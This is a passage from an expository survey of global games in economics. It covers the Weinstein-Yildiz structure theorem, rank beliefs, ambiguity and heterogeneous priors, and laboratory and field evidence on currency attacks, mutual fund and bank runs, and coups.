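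Van Damme and Carlsson raised the problem themselves with an example in which stag hunters come across hares independently. If each of ten hunters has a 1% chance of coming across a hare, cooperation can survive up to a safe payoff of about 0.91, compared with 0.1 when the hunters make separate estimates of the same hare population. For a group of any fixed size, cooperation can survive at any safe payoff below 1 if the independent hares are rare enough.

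Harsanyi's 1973 theorem on independent payoff shocks explains why such uncertainty does not select an equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Bob play the investment game with θ = 0.4, but each player's own return also includes a private amount, equally likely to be anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05. The two amounts are independent. There are still three equilibria:

- Both always invest, since each gets at least 0.35.
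- Neither ever invests, since anyone who did so alone would lose at least 0.55.
- Each invests if their private amount is above about −0.011, which happens 61% of the time.

As the shocks shrink, the 61% approaches 60%, the probability in the mixed equilibrium of the original game. As with the hares, Ann learns nothing about Bob's private amount from her own, so doubts cannot spread.

Large independent shocks can also produce a single equilibrium. If each player's return is normally distributed around a known average, independently of the other's, there is only one equilibrium, whatever the average, when the standard deviation is at least 0.4. That is large compared with the range of states with two strict equilibria, which has a width of 1. Morris and Shin distinguish this effect from uniqueness in global games, where even a tiny amount of noise is enough.

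### Any surviving action can be selected

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) make a more general objection in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. They show that a modeller who is free to choose the form of a small perturbation can select any equilibrium.

A hierarchy of beliefs describes each player. The first level is the player's belief about θ, the second is the belief about θ and the other players' first-level beliefs, and so on. An action is rationalizable for a player with a given hierarchy if it survives iterated elimination.

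The theorem applies to games with finitely many players and actions that satisfy a richness condition, meaning that every action of every player is strictly dominant in some possible state. If an action is rationalizable for a belief hierarchy from a model with finitely many states and player types, then there are hierarchies arbitrarily close to the original for which it is the only rationalizable action. It remains the only one after any sufficiently small further change in beliefs.

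Two hierarchies are close if they almost agree on the first k levels for some large k, even if they differ completely at higher levels. Weinstein and Yildiz chose this definition because a researcher can learn about only finitely many levels of people's beliefs, and only with some error.

The investment game shows how the proof works. If it is common knowledge that θ is 0.4, both actions are rationalizable. We can make investing the only one as follows:

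1. Imagine a Bob who is certain that θ is 1.2. He invests whatever he expects Ann to do.
2. Imagine an Ann who is certain that θ is 0.4 and that she faces this Bob. She invests because she expects him to.
3. Imagine another Bob, who is certain that θ is 0.4 and that he faces this Ann. He invests too.

Each further step adds one level of belief that matches common knowledge of θ = 0.4. After a hundred steps, a player is certain that θ is 0.4, certain that the other player is certain of it, and so on for a hundred levels. Investing is still this player's only rationalizable action. If the chain instead starts with a Bob who is certain that θ is −0.2, staying out is the only rationalizable action at every step.

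These players are badly wrong about each other, but the theorem does not depend on their errors. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that the perturbed beliefs can also come from a model with a common prior, and they illustrate this with two versions of the e-mail game. In both, θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or some other value. If it is 0.4, the computers exchange confirmations, each with a 50% chance of being lost.

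A player who knows that θ is 0.4 thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other player's message count is the next lower one. If the other possible value of θ is −0.4, staying out is dominant at that value and spreads from there to every message count. If the other value is 1.2, investing is dominant and spreads instead, because a 2/3 chance that the other player invests is more than the 60% a player needs to invest.

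Weinstein and Yildiz therefore agree with Carlsson and van Damme about uniqueness but not about selection. Any hierarchy with several rationalizable actions has others close to it with only one, so having several is a borderline case. But the action that survives depends on which nearby hierarchy the players have. A researcher who can check only finitely many levels can't rely on payoff dominance or risk dominance to choose among the rationalizable actions. The only predictions that hold for all nearby beliefs are those true of every rationalizable action. At θ = 0.4, both actions are rationalizable for each player, so neither can be ruled out.

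### What should count as a small change?

In the two e-mail examples, θ has a 50% chance of not being 0.4 before any messages arrive. Players' beliefs come close to common knowledge that θ = 0.4 only after many messages. Kajii and Morris's test of robustness instead requires the original payoffs to be very likely from the start. By that standard, a small perturbation can still make staying out the only outcome at θ = 0.4, but no small perturbation can make investing the only outcome. Risk dominance therefore keeps its special status if we measure closeness to common knowledge by the prior.

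Weinstein and Yildiz reply that real situations often have no earlier stage at which everyone agrees on the odds. People have beliefs, and the modeller invents the prior to describe them. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that a researcher can say more when such a stage exists. Suppose a researcher assigns a 45% chance to each e-mail example and a 10% chance to common knowledge of θ = 0.4. If the researcher then learns that Ann knows that θ is 0.4 through at least eleven levels, the chance of common knowledge rises to 99.6%, because e-mail exchanges that long are rare.

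Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argues that the richness condition makes the test unnecessarily demanding in many settings, because it drops essentially all assumptions of common knowledge about payoffs. Suppose it is common knowledge that θ is above 0. Joint investment is then always an equilibrium, so no change in beliefs can make staying out the only rationalizable action. If states above 1 are possible, a small change in beliefs can still make investing the only rationalizable action.

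Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, question the assumption that all players can reason to unlimited depth. If players think there is a small chance that others reason only to a limited depth, several actions can remain rationalizable even when beliefs change slightly. This undermines the claim that having several rationalizable actions is a borderline case.

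### Where players think they rank

In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007), Morris and Shin respond to Weinstein and Yildiz by asking what makes the global-game perturbation reasonable. They argue that what matters is where players think they rank among the others, and that critics have taken the noisy signals too literally.

In the two-player game, a player's rank belief is the probability they assign to having the higher payoff parameter or, in this case, the higher signal. Let r(x) denote the rank belief of a player who estimates θ at x. If both players use x as their cutoff, a player at the cutoff believes the other will stay out with probability r(x), so the expected payoff from investing is x − r(x). With a flat prior, r(x) is always 1/2, so the cutoff is the usual 1/2.

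In *Common belief foundations of global games*, Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016) prove that only one action is rationalizable whenever there is approximate common certainty of rank beliefs. They argue that this condition drives the selection results in global games. When rank beliefs are uniform, meaning that players consider every rank equally likely, the only rationalizable action in the investment game is the risk-dominant one.

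The reason there is only one equilibrium is different from the reason it has a particular cutoff. If both players always thought they had a 60% chance of having the higher signal, there would still be only one equilibrium, but its cutoff would be 0.6 instead of 0.5.

Rank beliefs don't have to be constant either. Morris and Shin show that there is still a unique equilibrium if rank beliefs never rise with the signal, because x − r(x) then equals zero only once. They compare falling rank beliefs to the reasoning of a student who gets a high mark but infers that the test was easy and most of the class did even better. Players could reason this way if middling states were less likely than extreme ones.

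A bell-shaped prior, like accurate public information, instead makes r(x) rise with x. If r(x) rises fast enough, x − r(x) can equal zero at several points.

The perturbations that select investing at θ = 0.4 are unusual in what each player believes about the other. In Weinstein and Yildiz's example, players have a normal prior, and the noise in both the prior and the private signals vanishes. If the prior is centred on 0.6, the cutoff approaches about 0.29, so a player with a signal of 0.4 invests. This player thinks there is only a 36% chance that the other's signal is lower. In the chain of imagined Anns and Bobs, each player with θ = 0.4 is certain that the other is one step closer to someone who thinks θ is 1.2.

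Uniform rank beliefs are plausible for investors who have no idea whether they are more optimistic than others, but not for a trader who has private evidence that θ is 0.4 and knows that published forecasts average 0.6, because such a trader has reason to think that others have seen better news. The condition also concerns every level of belief, so a researcher who can check only finitely many levels can't confirm it. Morris, Shin and Yildiz's result gives a reason to find the global-game selection plausible in some settings, but it does not refute the structure theorem.

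Their proof covers only finitely many players, while most models of currency attacks and bank runs have a continuum. Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, develop a way to describe beliefs about beliefs in a large population and show that the condition on uniform rank beliefs still leads to a single outcome.

### The same logic without private information

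Similar reasoning can select an equilibrium when nobody is uncertain about payoffs. In their survey, Morris and Shin place a continuum of players along a line. A player at location x gets x − 1 + l from investing, where l is the share of neighbours who invest, weighted towards closer neighbours. Everyone knows everyone else's location and payoffs.

If the weights on neighbours follow the same bell curve as beliefs about the other player's signal, the calculation is the same as in the investment game. Players to the right of 1/2 invest and players to the left stay out. If players interacted only with others at their own location, there would be several equilibria at every location between 0 and 1.

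The line also shows when one dominance region is enough. If x in the payoff is replaced with any function of location that is always below 1/2 and falls below 0 over some stretch of the line, players in that stretch never invest. Players just outside it have about half their neighbours inside, so they would lose money by investing too, and the same reasoning then applies to the players next to them, and so on along the whole line. If interaction is local enough, nobody invests, even though investing is not dominant at any location. The original investment game needs both regions because θ may lie on either side of 1/2.

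We can also read x as a date. Suppose each player acts once, at a known time, and the payoff depends on what others do shortly before and after. If investment conditions improve steadily, players invest after date 1/2 and not before it.

David Frankel and Ady Pauzner developed a more realistic version, partly with Krzysztof Burdzy. In their models, everyone sees θ as it changes at random, but each player can change action only occasionally. A player choosing now must consider what others will do later, when θ may be different. If θ is just below the level at which investing is dominant, it may soon rise above that level, and players choosing then will invest. This makes investing attractive now, and the same argument then applies at lower values of θ. Under suitable conditions on how θ moves, there is only one equilibrium, in which players invest when θ is above 1/2.

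Change over time does not always have this effect. Suppose instead that people see yesterday's θ exactly, get private signals of today's, and can all choose again each day. Yesterday's θ then acts as a public signal, so there may be several equilibria unless the private signals are accurate enough. Even when there is only one equilibrium, yesterday's θ has a disproportionate influence on what people do. Morris and Shin find that, for a given strength of the economy today, a currency attack is more likely if the economy has just improved, because people still give weight to the weaker state they all saw yesterday.

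These models show that selection can also arise without private noise. The risk-dominant outcome isn't inevitable, though, because in some larger games the pattern of interaction determines which action spreads, just as the shape of the noise does in a global game.

### When players choose what to learn

In standard global games, players get their signals for free. Christian Hellwig and Laura Veldkamp showed that when players must choose what information to buy, those who want to act alike also want to know what others know. This can create several equilibria in the choice of information, for example if a news report is worth buying only when others buy it.

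Uniqueness also depends on the kind of information players can get. Suppose Ann and Bob can cheaply buy a test that reveals whether θ is above any number they name. If Bob tests whether θ is above 0.3 and invests only if it is, Ann's best action also changes at exactly 0.3, so she wants the same test. The same holds for any other number between 0 and 1, so every such cutoff gives an equilibrium.

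Ming Yang found multiple equilibria in a model where players can choose any kind of information and pay according to how much it reduces their uncertainty. Nearby states are no harder to tell apart in this model than distant ones. Morris and Yang later showed that the equilibrium is unique if perfectly sharp distinctions between neighbouring states are impossible or infinitely expensive. As information becomes cheap, players then act on the Laplacian belief, as in a standard global game.

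Uniqueness therefore doesn't require additive noise, but it does require that similar states be somewhat hard to tell apart. That seems realistic for someone judging a bank's health from its accounts, but less so if everyone can easily check whether a published figure has crossed a particular threshold.

### Players who openly disagree

In most global games, players have different information but start from the same prior. Kuhle (2013), in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, lets them start from different priors in the basic regime-change game. Each person's prior has standard deviation τ, but its mean varies across the population with standard deviation s. Everyone knows how much people disagree. There is then only one threshold equilibrium, whatever the other parameters, exactly when

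(τ²/σ)² + s² ≥ 1/(2π).

When s is 0, this is the condition Metz found for a common prior. If σ and τ are both 0.3, a common prior allows several equilibria, but disagreement of about s = 0.27 or more leaves only one. If s is at least 0.4, there is only one equilibrium even if private signals carry no information.

To see why, suppose people expect the status quo to fall in slightly more states. Those who were almost indifferent now attack, and several equilibria are possible only if enough of them do so to fulfil that expectation. Strong disagreement leaves few people near indifference. The same effect explains why large independent payoff shocks produce one equilibrium, and why the threshold is 0.4 in both cases. Kuhle finds that enough disagreement also ensures a single equilibrium strategy when people learn from prices or from one another's actions, whereas more accurate private signals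 do not.

### When players don't know how accurate their signals are

Ui (2024), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, considers players who don't know how accurate their signals are and judge each action by whichever accuracy they think possible would be worst for that action. Suppose a project pays each investor 2 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Conditions have a 50% chance of being good, and the project succeeds only if they are good and more than two thirds of people invest. Without further information, there is one equilibrium in which everyone invests and another in which nobody does.

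Now each person gets a private signal that conditions are good or bad. It is correct with some probability between 50% and 100%, but nobody knows which:

- A person with a bad signal fears that it is fully accurate and the project is sure to fail, so they stay out.
- A person with a good signal fears that signals are worthless. Half of the others would then have bad signals and stay out, and the project would fail. This person stays out too.

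The game has only one equilibrium, in which nobody invests. If everyone knew that the signals were worthless, both original equilibria would remain, so not knowing a signal's quality has a different effect from knowing that it is poor.

Ui finds that this kind of ambiguity favours whichever action has a guaranteed payoff. Suppose the players in the investment game have a prior centred on 0.6 with τ = 0.3. They would invest at private signals above 0.18 if they knew that σ was 0.2, and above −0.44 if they knew it was 0.3. If they know only that σ is between 0.2 and 0.3, they use the more cautious cutoff of 0.18.

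Ambiguity about the quality of signals can also leave one equilibrium where signals known to be inaccurate would allow several. This happens if the quality is ambiguous enough and the safe action, the one with a certain payoff, is also the better choice for someone who holds the Laplacian belief before any signal arrives. In a currency attack, the safe action is not to attack, so news of uncertain quality makes a crisis less likely. Such news makes a crisis more likely when lenders are deciding whether to renew a loan, because their safe action is to pull out.

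### Private sunspots

Players may also see private signals unrelated to payoffs. Suppose it is common knowledge that θ is 0.4, and Ann and Bob each toss a coin in private. The coins are linked so that they match 80% of the time. In one equilibrium, each player invests on heads and stays out on tails. A player with heads knows there is an 80% chance that the other will invest, which is more than the 60% needed, while a player with tails knows the chance is only 20%. Exactly one of them invests 20% of the time, which never happens in an equilibrium that depends on a sunspot they both see.

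Weinstein and Yildiz cite a result by Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel that goes further. If payoffs are common knowledge and players may disagree about the odds, private signals irrelevant to payoffs can support any combination of rationalizable actions, with any probabilities.

In the standard global game, the coins do not affect the players' choices, for the same reason that a public sunspot does not. If investing is the only action that survives elimination at a signal of 0.6, Ann invests at that signal whether her coin shows heads or tails.

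## Do people and markets behave as the theory predicts?

In laboratory experiments, most people use threshold strategies, and their thresholds usually move in the predicted direction when payoffs change. But the thresholds often differ from the predicted values, and private information has less effect than the theory predicts. Data from markets and politics suggest that people's choices depend on what they expect others to do, but seldom show whether there is one equilibrium or several.

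### A currency attack in groups of fifteen

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels turned Morris and Shin's currency model into an experiment with students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. In groups of 15, each student chose between options A and B, and the instructions did not mention currencies or attacks. Each standard session had 16 rounds of ten decisions.

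Option A, the safe choice, paid a fixed amount T, which was 20 for half of the session and 50 for the other half. Option B, the attack, paid Y if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. The computer drew Y at random from between 10 and 90. A higher Y stood for a weaker currency, so it raised the reward and also lowered the number of attackers needed, which was

15 × (80 − Y)/Z.

Z was 60 in most sessions and 100 in the others. With Z = 60 and Y = 50, for example, an attack needed eight students to succeed. In some sessions everyone saw Y, while in others each student saw only a private signal within 10 of Y. After each round, the students learned the true Y and how many had chosen B.

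Suppose T is 20 and Z is 60. If everyone sees Y, there are two equilibria whenever Y is between 20 and 76, one in which everyone attacks and one in which nobody does. With private signals there is only one equilibrium, in which students attack when their signal is above 41.8.

As the noise vanishes, the cutoff approaches 44, which we can check with the Laplacian rule. A student who sees 44 needs at least eight of the other 14 to attack. Under this rule, every number of other attackers from 0 to 14 is equally likely, so the chance of this is 7/15 and attacking is worth 20.5 on average, slightly more than the safe 20. Just below 44, success requires one more attacker, so attacking is worth only 17.6.

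Most students used thresholds. According to an earlier version of the study (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels 2001, in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*), 92% of first-time participants' strategies fitted a threshold and avoided dominated choices. On average, about 11 of the 15 students in a group behaved this way in the first round, and at least 13 did in the last four rounds. The proportion was about the same when everyone saw Y, even though the theory allows equilibria without thresholds in that case.

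The next table compares the predictions with the average thresholds in *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, Heinemann's lecture slides on the experiment.

| T and Z | Private signals: predicted | Private signals: observed | Everyone sees Y: global-game limit | Everyone sees Y: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 100 | 32.4 | 29.7 | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| 20 and 60 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 44.0 | 37.6 |
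| 50 and 100 | 61.0 | 55.3 | 60.0 | 52.8 |
| 50 and 60 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 53.2 |

Students attacked less readily when the safe option paid more and when an attack needed more people, as the theory predicts. Payoff dominance can't explain the effect of the number needed, because it puts the threshold at T however many attackers are needed. The most cautious rule, attacking only when one person is enough, can't explain the effect of the safe option's payoff.

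The theory predicts the exact cutoffs less well. With private signals, the prediction was very accurate when T was 20 and Z was 60, but students attacked much more readily than predicted when T was 50. When everyone saw Y, average thresholds always lay between the payoff-dominant equilibrium and the global-game limit.

Many students wrote in a questionnaire that they chose B whenever their number exceeded T by some margin, often 10 or 20, which they adjusted with experience. This helps explain why, when T was 20, groups that had already played with T = 50 used thresholds about 5 points lower than groups that had not. With T = 50, they had learned to choose B at numbers only slightly above T, and they seem to have kept that small margin.

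Larger payments made students more cautious. In one session with private signals, some decisions paid €1 per point, and the average threshold was 57 when T was 20 and 65 when T was 50. In a similar session where everyone saw Y, the thresholds were 47 and 57. These two sessions, only one of each kind, suggest that the close match at 41.8 may depend on the small stakes.

Group size also affects coordination roughly as the theory predicts. In the minimum-effort game, where the result depends on the lowest contribution, the global-game condition for high effort is harder to meet in larger teams. Heinemann and colleagues cite experiments by John Van Huyck and others in which pairs reached the efficient outcome even in unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 did so only if they had first coordinated successfully in another version of the game.

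### Why the small effect of private information is awkward

After allowing for other differences between sessions, Heinemann estimates that private signals raised the average threshold by 3.6 points, on a scale where Y had a range of 80 points. The theory instead predicts that all groups will settle on nearly the same threshold when signals are private, whereas one group could settle on 25 and another on 70 when everyone sees Y.

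Attacks were not consistently harder to predict when everyone saw Y than when people had private signals. For T = 20 and Z = 60, the level of Y above which attacks succeeded had a standard deviation across groups of 4.5 points when everyone saw Y and 4.0 with private signals. For T = 50, the standard deviations were 2.2 and 2.8. Within a session, attacks were slightly easier to predict when everyone saw Y. The range of Y in which some attacks succeeded and others failed was 2.6 points wide on average, compared with 3.7 with private signals.

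The small effect also went against Heinemann and Illing's theoretical prediction that attacks become less likely as private signals become more precise. Showing everyone the exact Y, the extreme case of precision, made attacks more likely.

If groups are about as predictable without private noise as with it, the noise can't be the main reason they are predictable. One possible explanation is that students in the sessions without noise were still uncertain about each other. They all knew Y, but not how cautious the others were or how well they understood the game. People may also judge even an exact number imprecisely, which would have the same effect as a private error. Other experiments support this idea, because people in them coordinated more often when the payoffs came from a narrower range, where they could learn to tell similar values apart.

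On this account, the global game correctly describes people's doubts about each other, but those doubts do not come from the signals that the experimenter controls. The equilibrium selection result would then still hold, but much of the theory's policy advice would no longer follow. If people remain uncertain about each other even when they all see the same number, publishing accurate data need not bring back multiple equilibria.

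However, the experiment doesn't rule out multiple equilibria, because it gave students no sunspot that might have moved some groups to a different threshold. Playing with T = 50 first changed the threshold by a few points, so a group's history can have a small effect.

### Learning to play it safe

*Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games* (Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, 2007) uses a simpler game to test whether people reason their way to the equilibrium or learn it. Two players each choose a safe or a risky action. The risky action pays 80 if both take it and nothing otherwise. The safe action pays X, which is 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 with equal probability. Each player sees one of five possible signals, which narrows X to two or three neighbouring values.

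Four rounds of elimination leave only the safe action at every signal. A player with either of the two highest signals expects X to be above 80, so the safe action is dominant. A player with the middle signal expects X to be 70 and sees a 1/3 chance that the other player has one of the two highest signals and so will play safe. The risky action is therefore worth at most 2/3 × 80, or about 53. The same reasoning rules out the risky action at the two lowest signals.

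Students played this game for 50 rounds with randomly changing partners. At the lowest signal, where the elimination argument takes the most steps, they often took the risky action at first. After about 30 rounds most had stopped, and by the end they took it only about 12% of the time. Their written comments gave no sign that they had worked through the elimination. They seem to have stopped taking the risk after it had repeatedly paid them nothing.

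To test this explanation, Cabrales and colleagues changed the payoffs to reduce the losses from mistakes while keeping the equilibrium the same. In the original game with X = 50, playing safe gains 50 against a safe opponent and loses 30 against a risk-taker. In the closest equivalent in the new game, the gain is 20 and the loss is 12. In both games, playing safe is better if the other player is more than 37.5% likely to play safe.

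The change should have made no difference if people reasoned their way to the equilibrium, but only four of the eight groups learned to play safe at the lowest signal. Two groups always took the risk by the end, and the other two did so 60% and 66% of the time. A unique equilibrium is therefore a poor forecast of behavior when people have little experience or little reason to learn.

In the last five rounds of the original game, students who knew X exactly took the risky action significantly more often than those with private signals. In the version with weaker incentives, there was no significant difference. Cabrales and colleagues conclude that learning and risk dominance both help explain the results.

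The same article cites an experiment by James Costain and colleagues in which people moved one after another. The results clustered around two outcomes both with and without private information, as a model by Costain had predicted. So private signals may do less to make outcomes predictable when people can see what others have done.

### Putting a price on doubts about others

An experimenter can also measure how uncertain people are about one another. A project might pay €15 if enough people join and nothing otherwise. If €6 is the least you would accept to give up your place in it, €6 is your certainty equivalent. Comparing this with the least you would accept in place of an ordinary lottery helps separate your doubts about other people from your general dislike of risk.

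*Measuring strategic uncertainty in coordination games* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004; final version 2009) reports such measurements for three coordination games and one lottery. How people played the coordination games varied with their risk aversion in the lottery, their age and their taste for new experiences. From the spread of answers, Heinemann and colleagues could estimate how likely a group was to succeed in many other games, often with reasonable accuracy.

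They also found that the best response to how people actually played was close to the global-game solution. Someone who knew the theory could therefore have used it to decide how to play, even though the other players had not decided by eliminating strategies.

### When clearer signals make people bolder

The experiments so far compared private signals with exact common information. In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* (2020), Szkup and Trevino also varied the accuracy of the private signals. Students at New York University were paired, and each decided whether to pay 18 to invest. If θ was between 0 and 100, an investment returned θ when both students invested and nothing when only one did. If θ was above 100, an investment succeeded even when only one student invested, and if θ was below 0, it always failed.

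Investing together is efficient when θ is above 18, but risk-dominant only above 36. The computer drew θ from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50. Since the average project is good, players with vague signals should rely on that average and invest even when their signals are fairly low. As signals become more accurate, players should become more cautious and raise their threshold towards 36.

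| Standard deviation of signal errors | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold | Observed when students also reported beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 0 | Several equilibria | 22.1 | Not tested |

About 93% of the students with private signals used thresholds, but more accurate signals made them bolder rather than more cautious. When both players saw θ exactly, more than three quarters of students set their threshold at the efficient level of 18. With very accurate private signals, being bolder earned students an average of 34.5 tokens per round, compared with 23.6 if they had followed the predicted equilibrium.

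To find out why, Szkup and Trevino asked other students to estimate θ and the chance that their partner would invest. The students estimated θ well, especially when their signals were accurate. But those with accurate signals overestimated the chance that their partner would invest, and those with vague signals underestimated it.

This contradicts the theory's central idea that players at the cutoff stay unsure about each other even when they are almost sure about θ. The students seem to have thought that being sure about θ meant they could also be sure about their partner. Given these beliefs, their choices were sensible.

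Each student kept the same partner for 50 rounds, so pairs might have learned to trust each other. But Szkup and Trevino found similarly efficient thresholds in a check with accurate signals where partners changed every round. The evidence on beliefs comes from only 58 students, and coordination may be harder in large groups. In the experiment with groups of 15, though, students were also bolder when they knew the state exactly.

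Szkup and Trevino (2025), in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, compared a simple game with a version in which each person decides alone. People bought too much information in both, but they relied too heavily on their private information only in the game. The second mistake therefore seems to come from having to think about someone else rather than from difficulty with statistics.

### How many steps do people take?

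Earlier experiments on guessing games and similar problems suggest that people rarely reason through more than about three levels of what others think. In the investment game with σ = 0.1, three rounds of elimination determine the best action only at signals below 0.25 and above 0.75. This limited reasoning can't explain a cutoff of 1/2, but the Laplacian shortcut can.

In symmetric two-action games with small noise, the shortcut and the full theory give the same cutoff, so an experiment that confirms this cutoff does not show which kind of reasoning people used.

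The global-game prediction differs from the simple rule of treating the other player's choice as a coin toss when players have different payoffs. If only Ann has to pay a fee of 0.2 to invest, both players use a cutoff of about 0.6 in the global game. Under the simple rule, Ann's cutoff would be 0.7 and Bob's would be 0.5. *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann 2024) tested games with this kind of asymmetry and found that the simple rule predicted people's choices better. People seem to allow for uncertainty about what others will do, but not for how others' choices depend on their own payoffs.

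*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) cites similar evidence from a 2021 experiment by Leif Helland and colleagues. In that experiment, models that assume people reason through only a limited number of steps often explained behaviour better than the global game did.

Limited reasoning also affects the value of public information. In Morris and Shin's model of public information, Ann estimated the state at 0.8 but chose 0.6 in equilibrium. If she had reasoned only one step, expecting the others to choose their own best estimates, she would have chosen 0.73.

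Camille Cornand and Heinemann found that people kept using their private signals even when their payoffs depended only on matching each other, which prevented full coordination. If people stop at the second level of reasoning, more accurate public information always raises welfare in this model, while more accurate private information can lower it if coordination is socially valuable. Morris and Shin's warning about public information therefore depends on people reasoning beyond the second level, which many do not.

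People give public information extra weight in some settings. Cabrales and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cornand in which participants in a speculative attack relied more on a public signal than on a private one.

### Why crises in weak economies do not settle the question

Outside the laboratory, currencies and banks tend to collapse when their fundamentals are weak, as in the American banking panics that Gorton studied. Economists face an identification problem because this pattern fits both a global game with one cutoff and a model with several equilibria.

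Suppose attacking a regime costs half of what a successful attacker gains, and people have nearly exact private signals of θ. The regime then falls whenever θ is at most 0.5. An economist measures θ with an error equally likely to be anything between −0.5 and 0.5. If the economist has no other information and measures 0.3, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.2 and 0.8, so regimes measured at 0.3 fall 70% of the time.

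In another world, everyone, including the economist, sees the regime's strength θ exactly. A sunspot triggers an attack with probability 1 − θ, so a regime with θ = 0.3 again falls 70% of the time. The two worlds produce the same frequency of collapse at every measured strength between 0 and 1, so more data on fundamentals and crises would not distinguish them.

The economist would need other evidence, for example on the size of the measurement error or what people knew in common. A third explanation is that people react to bad news without caring what others do. Researchers can test this more easily by looking for something that makes other people's actions matter more without making the fundamentals worse.

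### Funds, advertisements and banks

Qi Chen, Itay Goldstein and Wei Jiang took this approach in a 2010 study of American equity mutual funds between 1995 and 2005. An investor who leaves a fund is paid at that day's price, but the fund often sells assets afterwards to raise the money, and the remaining investors bear the cost of those sales. If half of a fund's investors leave and selling its assets costs 2% of their value, those who stay lose about 2%, compared with about 0.1% if selling costs only 0.1%. Investors in funds with hard-to-sell assets therefore have more reason to fear each other's withdrawals.

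Chen and colleagues found that poor returns led to more withdrawals from funds whose assets were hard to sell than from funds whose assets were easy to sell. This difference largely disappeared in funds held mainly by large investors, who have less reason to run because they would bear more of the damage from their own withdrawals.

The second result makes it less likely that investors were just reacting to some other weakness of funds with hard-to-sell assets. The study is therefore good evidence for strategic complementarities. Chen and colleagues derived their predictions from a global game, but a model with several equilibria could fit the same results if panics become more likely as other investors' withdrawals do more damage.

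Michael Chwe studied the value of publicity in television advertising. Someone who sees an advertisement during the Super Bowl, the American football final, knows that millions of others are watching too. That knowledge matters for a product such as a new kind of computer, which is more useful if other people buy it, but not for one such as batteries.

Chwe compared brands that advertised on American network television in the late 1980s. Brands whose buyers care what others buy tended to choose more popular programmes and to pay more per viewer. This fits a publicity multiplier, since viewers who know that many others are watching are worth more to these advertisers. But the advertisers may have chosen these programmes for other reasons, and Chwe did not measure what viewers believed about each other. The finding also fits a game with several equilibria, where publicity could help buyers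 settle on the better one.

Bank runs provide more direct evidence on how far fundamentals determine the outcome. Marco Cipriani and colleagues (2024) used records of payments between banks to trace deposits during the American banking panic of March 2023. They identified 22 banks that suffered runs, far more than failed, and found that large institutional depositors drove the runs.

These banks tended to have weak fundamentals, but many others with similar weaknesses had no run. Banks with publicly traded shares were also more likely to have a run. All depositors can see a share price fall, so this pattern fits models in which prices help people coordinate. The evidence does not prove that there were several equilibria, because depositors may have known something about the banks that is not in the data.

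### A structural model of coups

Most of these studies test one prediction at a time. In July 2026, Baker and colleagues instead estimated a complete regime-change game from the history of coups. Their data cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021, or 10,764 country-years. At least one coup attempt occurred in 839 of these country-years, 376 of which count as successes.

The model has two stages. A coup attempt takes place if the benefit of overthrowing the government, b, is above zero. People then see private signals of the regime's strength and decide whether to join. Those who join gain b if the coup succeeds and lose 1 if it fails. When the signals are nearly exact, the regime falls if its strength is at most

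b/(1 + b).

If b is 1, regimes with strengths up to 0.5 fall, and if b is 3, regimes with strengths up to 0.75 fall. Baker and colleagues let b and the regime's average strength depend on the previous year's income, political institutions and other conditions. They then estimated the effects of these conditions by finding the values that made the recorded coups and their outcomes most likely.

The clearest estimates concern when coup attempts occur. Attempts are less common in richer, faster-growing and more democratic countries, and where the regime has lasted longer. For a country with an 8% chance of an attempt in a given year, the estimates imply that doubling income per person would reduce the chance to a little over 6%. The estimates for regime strength are less precise because they rely only on years with coup attempts.

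The accuracy of people's signals is harder to estimate, because it requires knowing how many people took part in each coup. Baker and colleagues assume that fewer than 10% of potential participants joined the coups recorded as conspiracies, and more than 90% joined those recorded as popular.

| Type of coup | Country-years | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 198 | 0% |
| Neither | 559 | 55% |
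| Popular | 82 | 87% |

Conspiracies with more participants succeed more often, as expected in a regime-change game. But part of this pattern may come from how a conspiracy is defined, since plotters the authorities catch early have had little time to gather support.

In the simplest version of the model, the signal errors have an estimated standard deviation of about 1.02, roughly the same as the variation in regime strength that the model leaves unexplained. This is below the limit of about 2.5 that guarantees a single equilibrium. But the estimation method assumes a single equilibrium, and Baker and colleagues do not compare it with a model that allows several, so the result does not test uniqueness. The estimate also changes with the 10% and 90% assumptions. If it is roughly right, the errors are as wide as the whole range of strengths in which participation can decide the outcome, much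 larger than the tiny noise in the standard theory.

Baker and colleagues also use the model to estimate how history might have differed, based on 5,076 country-years with complete data, 398 of them with coups. If every country had been one standard deviation more democratic, there would have been about 7% fewer coups. More reliable information would have barely changed the number of coups or their success rate, but it would have reduced the number of popular coups that failed from three to about one.

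These answers follow partly from the model's structure. In the model, coup attempts depend only on the benefit of a coup, so neither a stronger regime nor better information can deter them. Greater use of "coup-proofing" (arrangements that protect a government from its own army) appears to increase successful coups by about 16%. Baker and colleagues point out that this is probably because governments adopt such measures when they are already in danger.
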